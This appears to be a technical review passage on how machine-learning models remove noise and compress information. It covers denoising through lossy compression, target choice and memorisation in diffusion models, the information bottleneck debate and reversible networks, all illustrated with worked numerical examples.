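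In the plane example, the noisy data have variance 1.01 along the plane's two axes and 0.01 along each of the other 98. A total allowed error of 1 puts the water level from the last section at 0.01. The 98 noise directions get no bits, and each axis of the plane gets ½ log₂(1.01/0.01), or 3.3 bits. So the code uses under 7 bits for each list of 100 numbers, and all its reconstructions lie in the plane. Their variance along each axis is 1.01 − 0.01 = 1, the same as that of the clean data.

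For the general case, Isik and Weissman use an error measure matched to the noise, so that no error within the permitted average has higher entropy than the noise. Any code that stays within that average must therefore use at least H(noisy data) − H(noise) bits, where H is entropy. Reporting the clean signal would use exactly that many. Under a mild condition on the noise, only reconstructions with the same distribution as the clean signal reach this minimum, so the best code must produce them.

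A random draw is a worse guess than the average. In the plane, its squared error is about 0.04, compared with 0.02 for the shrinkage rule. But the draws have the right spread, whereas shrinkage pulls every point inwards, so the draws may be better for learning the distribution of clean data.

Isik and Weissman tested the method on 202,599 photographs of celebrities. They added Gaussian noise to the photographs, compressed them with JPEG, and trained a network on the results to predict each photograph's gender label. When the noise was below about 25 grey levels out of 255, the network reached 96.8% accuracy on clean test images, compared with 96.6% for a network trained on the whole original collection. The difference is small, and JPEG is far from the ideal codes in the theorem. The method also beat training directly on noisy photographs at every noise level, but both had the same storage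 budget, and compression allowed more photographs to fit within it.

In a more informative test, Isik and Weissman fixed the variance of the noise at 1,600 (a standard deviation of 40 grey levels) and varied the strength of the compression. Accuracy was highest when the squared error of the compression was closest to 1,600, and it fell on both sides. The theory explains the drop at smaller errors, because reconstructions with an allowed error D′ below σ² keep noise of variance σ² − D′. This is a reason to choose an ε near the size of the noise, but doing so requires knowing that size. Isik and Weissman knew it because they had added the noise themselves.

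The theorem shows that compressing data to the right level of error is enough to remove noise. Tweedie's formula can also remove noise, without encoding the data.

### Discarding weak features and discarding strong ones

Removing noise that lies off the manifold loses no information about the answer. Removing weak but real signal does lose some, yet it can still improve predictions. *Data coarse graining can improve model performance* (Nguyen, Schwab and Ngampruetikorn, 2025) shows this with a model simple enough to solve exactly.

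In their model, the answer is a weighted sum of P input features plus noise. The features are independent and have equal variance, and the true weights are random numbers between −1 and 1. The learner fits its own weights to N examples by ridge regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. Before training, the experimenter deletes some features, starting with those that have the smallest true weights, starting with those that have the largest, or at random.

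The table gives the expected squared error that their formula predicts, as a multiple of the variance of the noise in the answers. There are three features for every four examples, the signal has four times the variance of the noise, and the penalty is the best one for each case.

| Features kept | Weakest deleted first | Deleted at random | Strongest deleted first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.15 | 1.15 | 1.15 |
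| 70% | 0.90 | 2.26 | 3.50 |
| 40% | 1.46 | 3.10 | 3.96 |
| 0% | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

Deleting the weakest 30% of the features removes under 3% of the signal and lowers the error by about a fifth. The learner has to estimate a weight for every feature it keeps, and each estimate adds some error. For a weak feature, this added error is larger than the error the feature removes. Past a certain point, the deleted features carry too much signal, and the error rises again. Deleting strong features raises the error from the start.

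When the penalty is close to zero, error spikes wherever the number of remaining features is about equal to the number of examples, which is part of a phenomenon called double descent. Because the spike moves as the number of features changes, it could produce a rise and fall on its own. Nguyen and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with the best penalty, as in the table. This removes the spike, but the dip in the first column remains.

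This result is limited as evidence about compression because the gain depends on knowing which features are relevant. The experimenter deletes features by their true weights, which a real learner does not know. All the features also have equal variance, so a code that minimises squared error would not favour the strong ones. It would do no better than random deletion, which makes predictions much worse here. Keeping every feature also works reasonably well in this example, with an error of 1.15 against 4 for a model that has learned nothing.

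### Predicting the clean image or predicting the noise

Diffusion models, the networks behind most image generators, are denoisers. During training, the programmer mixes each clean image x with random noise e to get

z = t·x + (1 − t)·e

where t is a random number between 0 (pure noise) and 1 (the clean image). The network receives z and t and learns to undo the mixing. To generate an image, a program starts from pure noise and uses the network to take many small steps from t = 0 to t = 1.

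The network can output the clean image x, the noise e, or the velocity x − e, which is the direction of the steps. Given z and t, any one of the three determines the other two, so the choice would not matter for a network with unlimited capacity. Since 2020 most designers have chosen the noise or the velocity.

*Back to Basics* (Li and He, 2025) argues that the choice between predicting the noise and predicting the clean image matters for real networks because clean images lie near a low-dimensional manifold and noise does not. A network that predicts the noise has to carry all of the noise's D values from input to output, whereas one that predicts the clean image can discard everything except the position on the manifold.

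The first test used artificial data with d = 2, placed in spaces with D = 2, 8, 16 and 512 by a fixed random projection. The network had five layers of 256 units each. Only the version that predicted clean data kept producing reasonable samples as D increased. The other two did poorly at D = 16 and failed completely at D = 512, where a layer of 256 units cannot carry 512 independent numbers. *One-step Latent-free Image Generation with Pixel Mean Flows* (2026) repeated the test on a spiral-shaped dataset using a seven-layer network that generates in a single step, with the same result.

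The image experiments used a transformer that cuts each picture into 256 square patches and represents each patch by 768 internal numbers. The table gives the FID, which measures distance from real images (lower is better).

| Network output | Pictures of 256 × 256 pixels (768 numbers per patch) | Pictures of 64 × 64 pixels (48 numbers per patch) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean image | 8.62 | 3.55 |
| Velocity | 96.53 | 3.46 |
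| Noise | 372.38 | 3.63 |

With small patches, the network has spare capacity and the three targets do about equally well. With large patches, only predicting the clean image works, and changing the amount of noise in training did not make the other two work. Li and He then passed each patch of 768 numbers through a narrow layer at the network's input. Clean-image prediction still worked when this layer was only 16 numbers wide, and widths between 32 and 512 improved the FID by up to about 1.3. This is decent evidence that patches of natural images have far fewer than 768 important directions.

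Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Noise-Transmission Burden of Diffusion Network*, calculate how much error such a narrow layer causes in a network that predicts noise. If the layer passes on r of the D directions, the noise in the other D − r never reaches the rest of the network, and nothing in the directions that get through helps to predict it. Subtracting the predicted noise from the noisy image therefore leaves that noise in, and the squared error is at least σ²(D − r), however powerful the later layers are. In the plane example, if the layer keeps 10 directions, including the two in the plane, a network that predicts noise has an error of at least 0.9, while one that predicts clean data can reach 0.02.

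The theorem holds for any data with finite variance, whether or not the data lie on a manifold. As the noise grows, the best error from predicting clean images stays bounded, while the error from predicting noise grows as σ². Kang and colleagues also tested adding a scaled copy of the noisy input to the network's output, so that the network itself no longer has to preserve the noise. Predicting noise without this addition gave an FID of 412.11. A widely used version, which only partly removes the need to preserve the noise, improved that to 52.28. An exact version reached 9.15, almost the same as the 9.13 for predicting clean images. In the exact version, the network is predicting a rescaled clean image. *Analyzing Learning-Dynamics Across Loss and Prediction Choices for Diffusion Models* (2026) derives a similar error floor for data on a flat subspace, for predicting velocity as well as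 noise.

Martin and colleagues dispute Li and He's explanation. In the toy experiment, the two-dimensional data had the same total variance at every D, but the total variance of the noise grew in proportion to D, so raising D also lowered the signal-to-noise ratio. Martin and colleagues found that raising D had little effect on which target worked best when they reduced the noise to keep this ratio fixed. Changing the ratio with D fixed at 256 did change the ranking of the targets.

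Their own rule applies to each direction separately. Where the noise in z is stronger than the signal, predicting clean data is easier, because the answer is close to zero, which leaves little to learn. Where the signal is stronger, predicting the noise is easier for the same reason. When they trained networks on Gaussian data in 1,024 dimensions, the moment when one target overtook the other matched this rule almost perfectly in each direction.

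The manifold still matters under this rule. In a direction off the manifold the signal is zero, so the noise is stronger at every t and clean data is always the better target. But the rule also means that d and D alone cannot determine the best target. Martin and colleagues also found that narrow layers favour clean-image prediction, in line with Kang and colleagues. *Rethinking the design space of Vanilla Pixel Diffusion Transformers* (2026) recommends predicting something close to the velocity in as many directions as the network can handle, and something close to the clean image in the rest.

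So dropping the noise inside the network saves capacity. The networks in the right-hand column of the table had enough capacity to carry the noise from input to output, and they generated images just as well.

### The training loss rewards copying

The formulas for the best denoiser have so far used the true distribution of the data. A real diffusion model trains on a finite set of images, and the best possible denoiser for a finite set follows directly from Tweedie's formula. It is a weighted average of the training images,

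x̂(y) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

where each weight wᵢ is proportional to exp(−‖y − xᵢ‖²/2σ²).

Suppose two training images are at squared distances 1.0 and 1.2 from y. At σ = 1 their weights are 52% and 48%, so the result is a blend of the two. At σ = 0.1 the nearer one has a weight of 99.995%. As the noise shrinks during generation, one image's weight approaches 100%, and the program outputs an exact copy of that image.

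This average exactly minimises the training loss, so a perfectly trained network would reproduce only the empirical distribution. *On Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2023) points out that real models, by contrast, routinely generate new images. *Does Generation Require Memorization?* (2025) concludes that any creativity in diffusion models must come from failing to minimise the training loss perfectly. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) treats explaining this failure as the central problem for a theory of memorisation.

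Yoon and others proposed in 2023 that a generated image counts as memorised if its distance to the nearest training image is less than a third of its distance to the second nearest. They chose one third because it agreed with human judgements. The rule misses a perfect copy of a photograph that appears twice in the training set, because the copy is equally close to both instances.

Gu and colleagues applied this rule to a leading image model trained on CIFAR-10. With all 50,000 training images, they found no copies among 10,000 generated ones. They still found almost none with 20,000 or 10,000 training images, but a noticeable number with 5,000 or 2,000. After ten times the usual amount of training on 1,000 images, over 90% of the images the model generated were copies.

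The largest training set at which a model still produces at least 90% copies was about 1,000 images at 32 × 32 pixels, just over 4,000 at 16 × 16, and about 8,000 at 8 × 8. Making the network two and a half times as wide raised this limit from about 1,000 to about 5,000. Adding layers raised it at first and then lowered it.

When Gu and colleagues attached random labels to the training images and let the network use them, more than 65% of its output was copies of those images, even when it trained on all 50,000. This is probably because the labels split the collection into small groups, each of which is easy to memorise. The same network had produced no copies without the labels, so a network that produces no copies may still be able to memorise.

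Gu and colleagues note that models that memorise much of their training data also score close to the best possible FID. The FID figures above therefore measure the quality of the images but not whether they are new.

### Two networks that learn the same thing

Kadkhodaie and colleagues found a stronger test of generalisation than counting copies. They trained pairs of denoising networks on non-overlapping sets of face photographs, then had both generate an image from the same starting noise. With sets of up to 100 photographs, each network reproduced a face from its own set. With 1,000, the results resembled distorted training faces. With 100,000, the two networks produced nearly identical faces, which resembled nobody in either set.

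At that size the learned denoiser hardly depends on which photographs were in the sample, so it has mostly discarded the sample's chance associations, the fourth kind of noise in the first section. The two networks' agreement does not prove that they are right, because they had the same design, which could lead them to the same mistake. Kadkhodaie and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and offer the quality of the faces as partial evidence against it.

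They also found that, near any given image, a denoising network shrinks the input along a set of directions, as in the plane example, but the directions and the amounts of shrinkage change from image to image. On photographs, the directions with little shrinkage were wave-like patterns that follow the outlines of objects and fill the smooth areas between them. Relatively few of these patterns are enough to represent a face, and the network suppresses the rest as noise.

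To find out whether this behaviour came from the photographs or from the network, Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained denoisers on artificial images that lie on a known low-dimensional manifold. For light noise, the best denoiser would project onto the directions along the manifold. The networks came close to this but also kept some wave-like patterns that are not part of the manifold. A network's design therefore biases what it keeps as signal, and the network recovers the manifold fully only when this bias matches the data. *On the Anisotropy of Score-Based Generative Models* (2025) supports this account for convolutional networks, which apply the same small filter across the whole image. Transformers do not appear to have the same bias towards waves.

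### When memorising starts

Limited capacity alone does not explain why networks avoid copying their training data, because many could store all of it. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (*Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, 2025) studied how long networks take to start copying. They trained networks of 4 million weights on between 128 and 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces, and checked the quality and originality of the generated images during training.

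Image quality reached its best level after about 100,000 training steps, whatever the size of the training set. The network began to copy training images later, after roughly 300 steps per image, or about 300,000 steps for 1,000 images and 10 million for 32,768. Between these two points it generates good new images, and this window grows linearly with the size of the training set. Below about 300 images the window should disappear, because copying would start before image quality had settled.

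The number of times the network sees each image does not explain why memorising takes longer with a larger training set. Bonnaire and colleagues used the whole training set at every step, so that every image appeared equally often whatever the size of the set, and the time before memorising still grew in proportion to the number of images. Wider networks started both generating good images and memorising sooner, by the same factor.

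Their explanation starts from the weighted average of training images. At low noise, this average jumps from one image to another over short distances, whereas the true score is much smoother. Gradient descent fits gradual variation before rapid variation, so the model comes close to the true score before it reaches the memorised one. They proved the same separation of times for a simplified two-layer network with random first-layer weights and Gaussian data, in the limit of high dimension.

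A second way to avoid memorisation is to use a training set so large, for a given number of weights, that the network can't represent the irregular function at all. No amount of training then produces copies. Bonnaire and colleagues call this architectural regularisation. Their experiments covered only networks with 1 million to 16 million weights and mostly used stochastic gradient descent with momentum, in which each step also carries on part of the previous one. With Adam, the optimiser most developers use, the same two moments appeared on artificial data, but after far fewer steps.

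If training stops inside the window, the network has stored less information about its training sample than it could have. This fits the claim about lossy compression, although the training objective does not require the network to discard information, and with longer training it would have stored the missing details.

### Smoothing that follows the manifold

A model can miss the exact minimum in many ways, and most of them would give bad images. *Diffusion Models and the Manifold Hypothesis* (Farghly, Potaptchik and colleagues, 2025) explains why the errors of diffusion models tend to produce plausible new data. The paper assumes that training gives a smoothed version of the exact score, which is the slope of the log density. Averaging the slopes of several functions gives the slope of their average, so smoothing the score amounts to smoothing the log density.

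A simple case shows why the logarithm matters. Let all the training points lie on a horizontal line in the plane, and let s be the small amount of noise that remains near the end of generation. The log density at horizontal position u and height v is

log[the sum over i of exp(−(u − xᵢ)²/2s²)] − v²/2s² + a constant

The training points appear only in the first term, which does not contain v. Averaging the log density over random vertical shifts with standard deviation σ replaces v² by v² + σ². This subtracts the same amount everywhere, which normalisation cancels. Only the smoothing along the line changes the density, and it fills the gaps between training points.

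A kernel estimate averages the density itself, which thickens the line. With s = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, the kernel estimate spreads points about 0.1 above and below the line, while the smoothed logarithm keeps them within about 0.01 of it. Farghly and colleagues prove that the result is exact for flat surfaces of any dimension.

The result holds approximately for curved manifolds, as long as smoothing moves points off the manifold by much less than the manifold's reach. Smoothing equally in all directions with standard deviation σ moves them by about σ√(D − d), where D is the ambient dimension and d is the intrinsic dimension. For the mug photographs, with 4,096 pixels and one intrinsic dimension, that is about 64σ. When the ambient dimension is high, the approximation therefore holds only for small σ.

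In experiments with points on a circle, increasing the smoothing first lowered the error on new points and then raised it. On a wavy circle, light smoothing produced new points along the waves, heavier smoothing produced a plain circle, and still heavier smoothing collapsed the points to the centre. Farghly and colleagues also used 100 handwritten 4s, each converted to a list of 32 numbers. Smoothing the score gave new digits that still looked like 4s, whereas the images from a kernel estimate deteriorated quickly.

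Farghly and colleagues conclude from the wavy circle that a finite sample is compatible with several manifolds, and that the kind of smoothing determines which one is recovered. On this view, a diffusion model's design determines which plausible manifold it learns, and this need not be the true one. How closely the training of real networks resembles smoothing is an open question, since they smoothed the exact score directly instead of training a network.

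Deliberate smoothing can reach the convergence rates expected under the manifold hypothesis. *Diffusion Models Are Statistically Optimal for Learning Low-Dimensional Multi-Modal Distributions* (2026) analyses data on several flat pieces of dimension k, using a score estimated from the examples by a formula rather than a network. For k of 2 or more, the distance between the generated distribution and the true one shrinks with the number of examples n as n^(−1/k), up to logarithmic factors, and the ambient dimension only multiplies the bound. In a simulation with 128 random three-dimensional pieces in a 48-dimensional space, the error in the score followed the intrinsic dimension. At k = 3, halving the distance takes eight times as many examples. If the rate depended on the ambient dimension of 48 instead, it would take about 280 trillion times as many.

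## Whether trained networks discard information about their inputs

Unlike an image generator, a network that only classifies the object in a photograph could discard the lighting, background and pose as well as the sensor noise. Many researchers have proposed that classifiers discard such information in their layers, and that they generalise because of it. The proposal is hard to test, mainly because the amount of information in a layer is hard to measure.

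### The information bottleneck

The usual formal version of the proposal is the information bottleneck, which Tishby and others introduced in 1999. Given an input X and a label Y, the problem is to find the representation Z that makes this quantity as small as possible:

I(X;Z) − β·I(Z;Y)

Here I(X;Z) is the number of bits Z holds about the input, and I(Z;Y) is the number it holds about the label. One more bit about the label offsets β more bits about the input. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy (2020), in *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning*, describe a closely related version that minimises I(X;Z) while keeping I(Z;Y) above a chosen threshold.

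Suppose a photograph shows a cat or a dog on one of four backgrounds, and all eight combinations are equally likely. The label is the animal, and the background is a nuisance. The table compares four possible representations, where lower scores are better.

| What Z records | I(X;Z) in bits | I(Z;Y) in bits | Score, β = 0.5 | Score, β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal and background | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
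| Animal only | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Background only | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With β = 2, the best representation keeps the animal and drops the background. With β = 0.5, the penalty for storing a bit about the label exceeds the reward, so the best representation records nothing. No value of β makes the background worth keeping.

The information bottleneck is lossy compression with a different measure of error. Water-filling would lose a hairline fracture in an X-ray before it lost the patient's position. The bottleneck would discard the position first, because its error is only the information lost about the label. But calculating the best representation Z requires the true joint distribution of inputs and labels. If most of the dogs in a small sample happen to stand on grass, the best Z for that sample will keep some information about the background.

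Ordinary training rewards a classifier for predicting the label, which raises I(Z;Y), but does not penalise I(X;Z). The training objective therefore does not require the network to compress its inputs.

### A compression phase in small networks

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017), in *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, reported that trained networks discard information about their inputs. They used an artificial task small enough to examine completely. Each input was 12 binary digits, giving 4,096 possible inputs, and each label was yes or no. The inputs fell into 64 groups, and the label depended almost entirely on the group, so most of the detail in an input was irrelevant.

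Their networks had layers that narrowed from 12 values to 2. The neurons used tanh, an S-shaped activation function whose output lies between −1 and 1. To measure information, they divided that range into 30 equal intervals and recorded only which interval each neuron's output fell into, a procedure called binning. They then calculated I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y) for each layer over all 4,096 inputs. They repeated the experiment from 50 random starting points and tracked both quantities through about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data).

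In the first few hundred epochs, the layers gained information about the label. Over the remaining thousands, they slowly lost information about the input, which Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby called the compression phase. They attributed this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent. After about 350 epochs, the error is small and the weight updates from one batch of examples to the next are mostly random. On their account, the weights then wander among settings that keep the error low, which erases details of the input. They believed that compression was "largely responsible for the absence of overfitting" in deep learning.

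Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained the networks in their main experiment on 85% of the inputs. But when they trained networks on only 5%, about 200 inputs, compression also removed information about the label, and they attributed the resulting overfitting largely to the compression phase.

### Why the true information never changes

A trained network ordinarily computes the same Z every time it receives the same X. The tanh function never gives the same output for two different inputs, so except for rare settings of the weights, each X has its own Z and can be identified from the exact value of Z. For 4,096 equally likely inputs, I(X;Z) is therefore 12 bits in every layer throughout training. Even a layer of two neurons can hold all 12 bits in the later decimal places of its outputs.

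Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues (2018), in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks*, make this argument and add that the mutual information is infinite for continuous inputs and activation functions such as tanh. When they repeated the binning calculation with narrower and narrower intervals, the rise and fall flattened into a constant 12 bits, so the compression phase came from the width of the intervals.

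In *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2019) explain the effect with a single neuron that computes tanh(wX), where X is Gaussian with variance 1. When w = 0.1, the outputs stay near zero and occupy a handful of the 30 intervals, so the binned output carries about 2.6 bits of information about X. When w = 1, the outputs fill the range and the information rises to 4.9 bits. When w = 100, nearly every output is almost exactly −1 or 1 and falls in one of the two end intervals, so the information drops to about 1.15 bits. The exact output identifies X in all three cases.

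Weights usually grow during training, so a tanh network passes through this sequence. A ReLU neuron's output has no upper limit. It is zero for half of the inputs, but the outputs for the other half spread out further as the weight grows, so the binned information keeps rising.

### Networks that generalise without compressing

Saxe and colleagues repeated the original experiment with ReLU neurons and found no compression phase, except in the output layer, which used an S-shaped function. The ReLU networks still generalised well. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU in larger networks trained on handwritten digits, using a different method to estimate the information.

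They also studied linear networks, which have no activation function, because the information in these networks can be calculated by formula. Without noise the formula gives an infinite answer, so they added Gaussian noise to the hidden layer for the calculation only. They looked for networks that did and did not compress, and that did and did not generalise, and found all four combinations.

| Network | Compression phase | Performance on new data |
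|---|---|---|
| tanh, original task | Yes | Good |
| tanh, trained on 30% of the inputs | Yes | Overfits modestly |
| ReLU, original task | No | Good |
| Linear | No | Good |
| Linear, as many examples as inputs | No | Overfits badly |

Saxe and colleagues also found evidence against the proposed mechanism, in which the randomness of stochastic gradient descent causes compression. They removed that randomness by training networks on the entire training set at every step, and the tanh networks compressed just as before. The change from consistent to mostly random weight updates also appeared in networks that never compressed.

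The noise they added for the linear calculation also shows a problem with every such measurement. A hidden value with variance 1 carries half a bit about the input when noise of variance 1 is added to it. If the weight before it is multiplied by 10 and the weight after it is divided by 10, the network gives the same output for every input and so generalises exactly as well, but with the same noise the hidden value now carries 3.3 bits. The measured information therefore cannot by itself explain how well the network generalises.

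Their last experiment supports part of the original idea. They gave a linear network 100 inputs, of which 30 helped to predict the answer and 70 were pure noise. The total information about the input, I(X;Z), rose throughout training. The information about the 70 noise inputs rose at first and then fell, while the network was still learning from the other 30. The network did reduce the noise in its representation, even though I(X;Z) rose. A change in I(X;Z) alone therefore doesn't show whether a network is discarding irrelevant information.

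### Networks with real noise

Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the problem of infinite information by putting noise into the network. Every hidden neuron adds a small random number to its output, in training and in use, so some information about the input is lost. They first checked that small amounts of noise have little effect on an ordinary network. A standard digit classifier made 50 errors on the validation images without noise, 50 with noise of standard deviation 0.05, 51 with 0.1, and about 2,200 with 0.5.

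In such a network, I(X;Z) depends on how many groups of inputs can be told apart despite the noise. Goldfeld and colleagues illustrate this with one neuron and four inputs, −3, −1, 1 and 3, where 3 has a different label from the others. If the noise is small and the four outputs are well separated, the neuron carries 2 bits about its input. As training increases the weight, the outputs for −3, −1 and 1 all approach −1 and become indistinguishable. The neuron then only separates 3 from the rest, so it carries 0.81 bits.

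They found the same effect in a noisy version of the 12-digit network. Information about the input fell when the representations of inputs with the same label formed tight clusters, and in these small-noise tests it tracked the clustering whether or not the information fell. The binned measurements on noiseless networks had also been tracking clustering, which does occur in trained networks but removes no information when there is no noise.

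Goldfeld and colleagues then trained the noisy tanh network with a constraint that stopped its neurons from reaching the ends of their range. The tight clusters and the compression disappeared, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. In the unconstrained network, the test loss began to climb after about 3,200 epochs while two of its layers were still compressing. The difference in accuracy is only one point on an artificial task, but it goes against the idea that compression made the network generalise.

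The measurement also requires many samples. Their theory called for 4 billion to guarantee an error of about 10% of the plotted range for a small network, but they used 4 million after checking that more made no difference. Binning does not work at all for a layer with many neurons. In their digit classifier, splitting each neuron's range in half was enough to tell almost all of 10,000 images apart in every layer throughout training.

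### Later estimates that found compression

Chelombiev, Houghton and O'Donnell (2019), in *Adaptive Estimators Show Information Compression in Deep Neural Networks*, objected to how Saxe and colleagues had binned the activations of ReLU networks. Those bins had equal widths and extended to the largest value any neuron reached during training, so layers with small values fell almost entirely into the lowest bin. Chelombiev and colleagues set new boundaries for each layer at each epoch, so that each bin contained equally many distinct values. Multiplying a layer's values by 10 does not change this measurement, which avoids the problem in the linear example above.

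With the new intervals, some ReLU networks compressed and others did not, depending only on their random starting weights. Averaged over 50 starting points, the effects mostly cancelled out. Several other activation functions without upper limits did show compression on average. A penalty on large weights produced strong compression in ReLU networks and also prevented overfitting, which fits the original proposal. Across networks, however, accuracy correlated significantly only with compression in the output layer, not in the hidden layers. Chelombiev and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator has no rigorous derivation and that their networks were tiny.

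Darlow and Storkey (2019), in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, studied this question in a realistic image classifier, a ResNet, which is a deep network in which each block of layers adds its result to its input. They trained the ResNet on 90,000 small colour photographs. For selected layers and stages of training, they then trained a second network to reconstruct the photograph from the layer's activity, using another 90,000 photographs, and tested it on a further 90,000. How well the second network predicts the pixels sets a minimum value for I(X;Z), the information the layer contains about the photograph.

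The minimum rose for the first 5 to 10 epochs, then fell until training ended at epoch 200. It fell by about 385 bits in the earliest layer with a reported figure and by about 97 bits in the last. Pictures generated from a layer's activity also became more varied. When the second network generated pictures from the activity that a photograph of a horse produced, it kept the original background colour at 10 epochs but later showed horses on many different backgrounds.

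Darlow and Storkey found the same decline in a network trained to reproduce its own input. Such a network has no irrelevant information to discard, and they called the result surprising. They suggest that it may learn a representation that is easier to decode, even if it holds less information. But the measured value is a minimum, which can fall while the true value stays the same, so the information may still be there even if the second network can no longer extract it. As they say, their method measures usable information. That may be a better quantity to study than I(X;Z), since the later layers also have to use what the earlier ones pass on, but it depends on the network doing the decoding.

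*A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) changes the quantity being measured instead of the estimator. The new quantity is based on synergy, the information that several variables give together but not separately. If Y records whether two coin tosses landed differently, either toss alone gives no information about Y, but the two together determine it. Westphal and colleagues argue that functions that combine their inputs in this way generalise better. Their measure of complexity showed a compression phase for all five activation functions they tested, whereas the standard measure showed one only for tanh.

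This does not settle the earlier dispute, because the new measure can fall without any loss of information about the input, and Westphal and colleagues still estimate it by binning, which they defend as good enough for tracking trends. Their best evidence for synergy itself comes from ResNets with 20 to 110 layers. In these networks, more synergy between the images and the random cropping and flipping applied in training was associated with a smaller gap between training and test performance (a correlation of −0.79).

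The two-level networks from the first section avoid the problem of infinite information, and the link between compression and generalisation was inconsistent in them too. Conklin, Hosking and colleagues have since applied the bottleneck to language models.

### Networks that keep everything until the last step

One can also test a network that discards nothing, such as the i-RevNet from the first section. Jacobsen and colleagues made it reversible by having each block split its values into two halves, a and b, and output b and a + F(b), where F can be any function, even one that is not reversible. Since the first output is b, one can compute F(b) and subtract it from the second output to recover a. If a = 3, b = 5 and F squares its input, the block outputs 5 and 28, and 28 − 25 gives back 3.

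Ordinary image networks also shrink the picture, which loses information. The i-RevNet instead rearranges the pixels, trading height and width for more values at each position. Jacobsen and colleagues rebuilt ImageNet photographs from its last reversible layer with a relative error of about 3 in a million, close to the limit of the computer's arithmetic. The table compares two versions of the i-RevNet with two similar networks that lose information. The error in the table is the share of ImageNet photographs for which the network's first choice among 1,000 classes is wrong.

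| Network | Reversible up to the last step | Weights | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | No | 26 million | 24.7% |
| RevNet | No | 28 million | 25.2% |
| i-RevNet, wide version | Yes | 181 million | 24.7% |
| i-RevNet, compact version | Yes | 29 million | 26.7% |

Both versions kept all the information about their inputs, but the wide one needed about seven times as many weights as the ResNet to match it, and the compact one's error was two percentage points higher. Jacobsen and colleagues expected further tuning to narrow the difference. An error of 24.7% on new photographs from 1,000 classes is good generalisation, so generalising well cannot require compression inside the network.

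Darlow and Storkey reply that a reversible network may gradually separate the relevant information from the irrelevant, so that the final step can discard the irrelevant part. That step does discard a great deal, since it averages 150,528 values down to 3,072 and converts these into 1,000 class scores. The predicted class carries at most 10 bits, compared with about 1.2 million bits in the raw photograph.

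Every image classifier with 1,000 classes discards information at its output, including one that has memorised random labels and is useless on new photographs. This loss follows from the definition of the task, so it cannot explain why some classifiers generalise and others do not. The difference is whether a classifier's output is unaffected by irrelevant details of the input, and a network can achieve this without losing information in the layers before the output.

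The reply is right about how the i-RevNet organises its information. The network shrinks most variation in its input almost to nothing without erasing it. Jacobsen and colleagues measured how its last reversible layer responds to small changes in a typical photograph. Out of 150,528 directions of change, 1,000 account for 80% of the response and 10,000 for 97%. When they kept only the main directions of the averaged last layer, accuracy on 100 of the classes fell significantly only if they kept 200 or fewer.

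So an i-RevNet would lose much of this detail if a little noise entered its last layer. Whether the network discards information depends on the resolution, as the dimension of a dataset does. It keeps everything at the computer's full precision but compresses heavily at a coarser one.

### A bound with two terms

Theorists have also tried to prove that a compressed representation guarantees good generalisation. A 2019 conjecture held that the gap between test and training error is at most roughly √(2^I(X;Z) / 2n) for n training examples. Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, explain that this fails because the argument behind it treats the encoder, the part of the network that computes Z, as fixed before training. In practice, training adjusts the encoder to the training data, and an encoder can memorise those data while I(X;Z) stays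 small, as the lookup table in the first section does.

Kawaguchi and colleagues prove a bound that takes this into account. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the gap is at most

√( [I(X;Z|Y) + I(φ;S)] / n )

I(X;Z|Y) is the number of bits Z holds about the input X beyond the label Y. In the cat and dog example, it is 2 bits for a representation that keeps the background and zero for one that keeps only the animal. I(φ;S) is the number of bits the encoder φ holds about the training set S.

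Suppose Z holds 20 irrelevant bits and the encoder learned from other data, so the second term is zero. With 50,000 examples, the bound is about 0.02 before constants. For the same 20 bits, the 2019 formula gives about 3, which is useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. A lookup table of 50,000 random labels in ten classes holds no irrelevant information, but its encoder has to store about 166,000 bits. The bound is then about 1.8, which correctly gives no guarantee for random labels.

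The bound gives a sufficient condition for generalisation, so a network that fails to meet it may still generalise. In the hidden layers of a reversible network, I(X;Z|Y) includes everything about a photograph except its class, which for a natural image is thousands of bits. The theorem can be applied to whichever layer gives the best guarantee, including the output, where only the second term remains. Kawaguchi and colleagues write that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control generalisation error, but "not the only or necessary way". In their experiments, estimates of the two terms predicted the generalisation gap well across a range of networks. The second term concerns the weights, so the theorem links compression of representations to a limit on what the network stores about its training set.

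### Dimension from layer to layer

Another way to look for compression is to estimate the intrinsic dimension of each layer's activity. Recanatesi and others (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, found that the estimated dimension rises through the early layers and falls through the later ones. They attributed the rise to the creation of new features and the fall to the selection of those that matter for the task.

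A small example shows why a network might add dimensions before discarding information. Take points in a plane with coordinates u and v, and label each by whether u and v have the same sign. Each class occupies two opposite quarters of the plane, so no straight line separates them. Adding a third coordinate equal to u·v puts one class above zero and the other below, so a flat boundary can separate them. The network can then drop u and v and keep only the product.

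In this example the points still lie on a two-dimensional surface after the third coordinate appears, although the surface now curves through three dimensions. In general, a layer with tanh or ReLU neurons cannot raise the true intrinsic dimension, because it can stretch distances only by a limited factor. An estimated rise must therefore have another cause, such as curvature, or slight variation in the input that the early layers enlarge until the estimator detects it. Schulte and Rügamer likewise argue that estimates for hidden layers cannot be tracking the true values. The estimates may still describe how the activity spreads out at the scale of neighbouring images. The later fall is easier to accept as real, since a layer can merge or flatten directions.

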